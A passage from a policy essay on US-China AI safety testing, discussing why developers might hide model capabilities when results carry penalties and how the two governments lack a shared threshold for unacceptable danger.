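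Once results have consequences, developers have a reason to hide what their models can do. If a high score on the biological test might delay a release, a company gains from a low one, and its government may quietly accept this if it wants to keep up with a rival. Sullivan points out that states can count missiles, but it is much harder to discern everything an algorithm can do. This is a good reason not to attach penalties to self-reported results. Without penalties, developers gain less from hiding an ability, though a government might still conceal one it wanted to use.

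Finally, the two governments have not agreed on how much danger is too much. China's framework grades risks, the Shanghai laboratory draws red and yellow lines, and the American cyber threshold is secret. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both saw at least minimal safeguards as positive but had not discussed definitions. If a model helped with 60% of a biological test, one government might call that unacceptable and the other might call it no more dangerous than a university library. They can compare methods without a shared threshold, but they would need one before a bad result could oblige either of them to stop a release.
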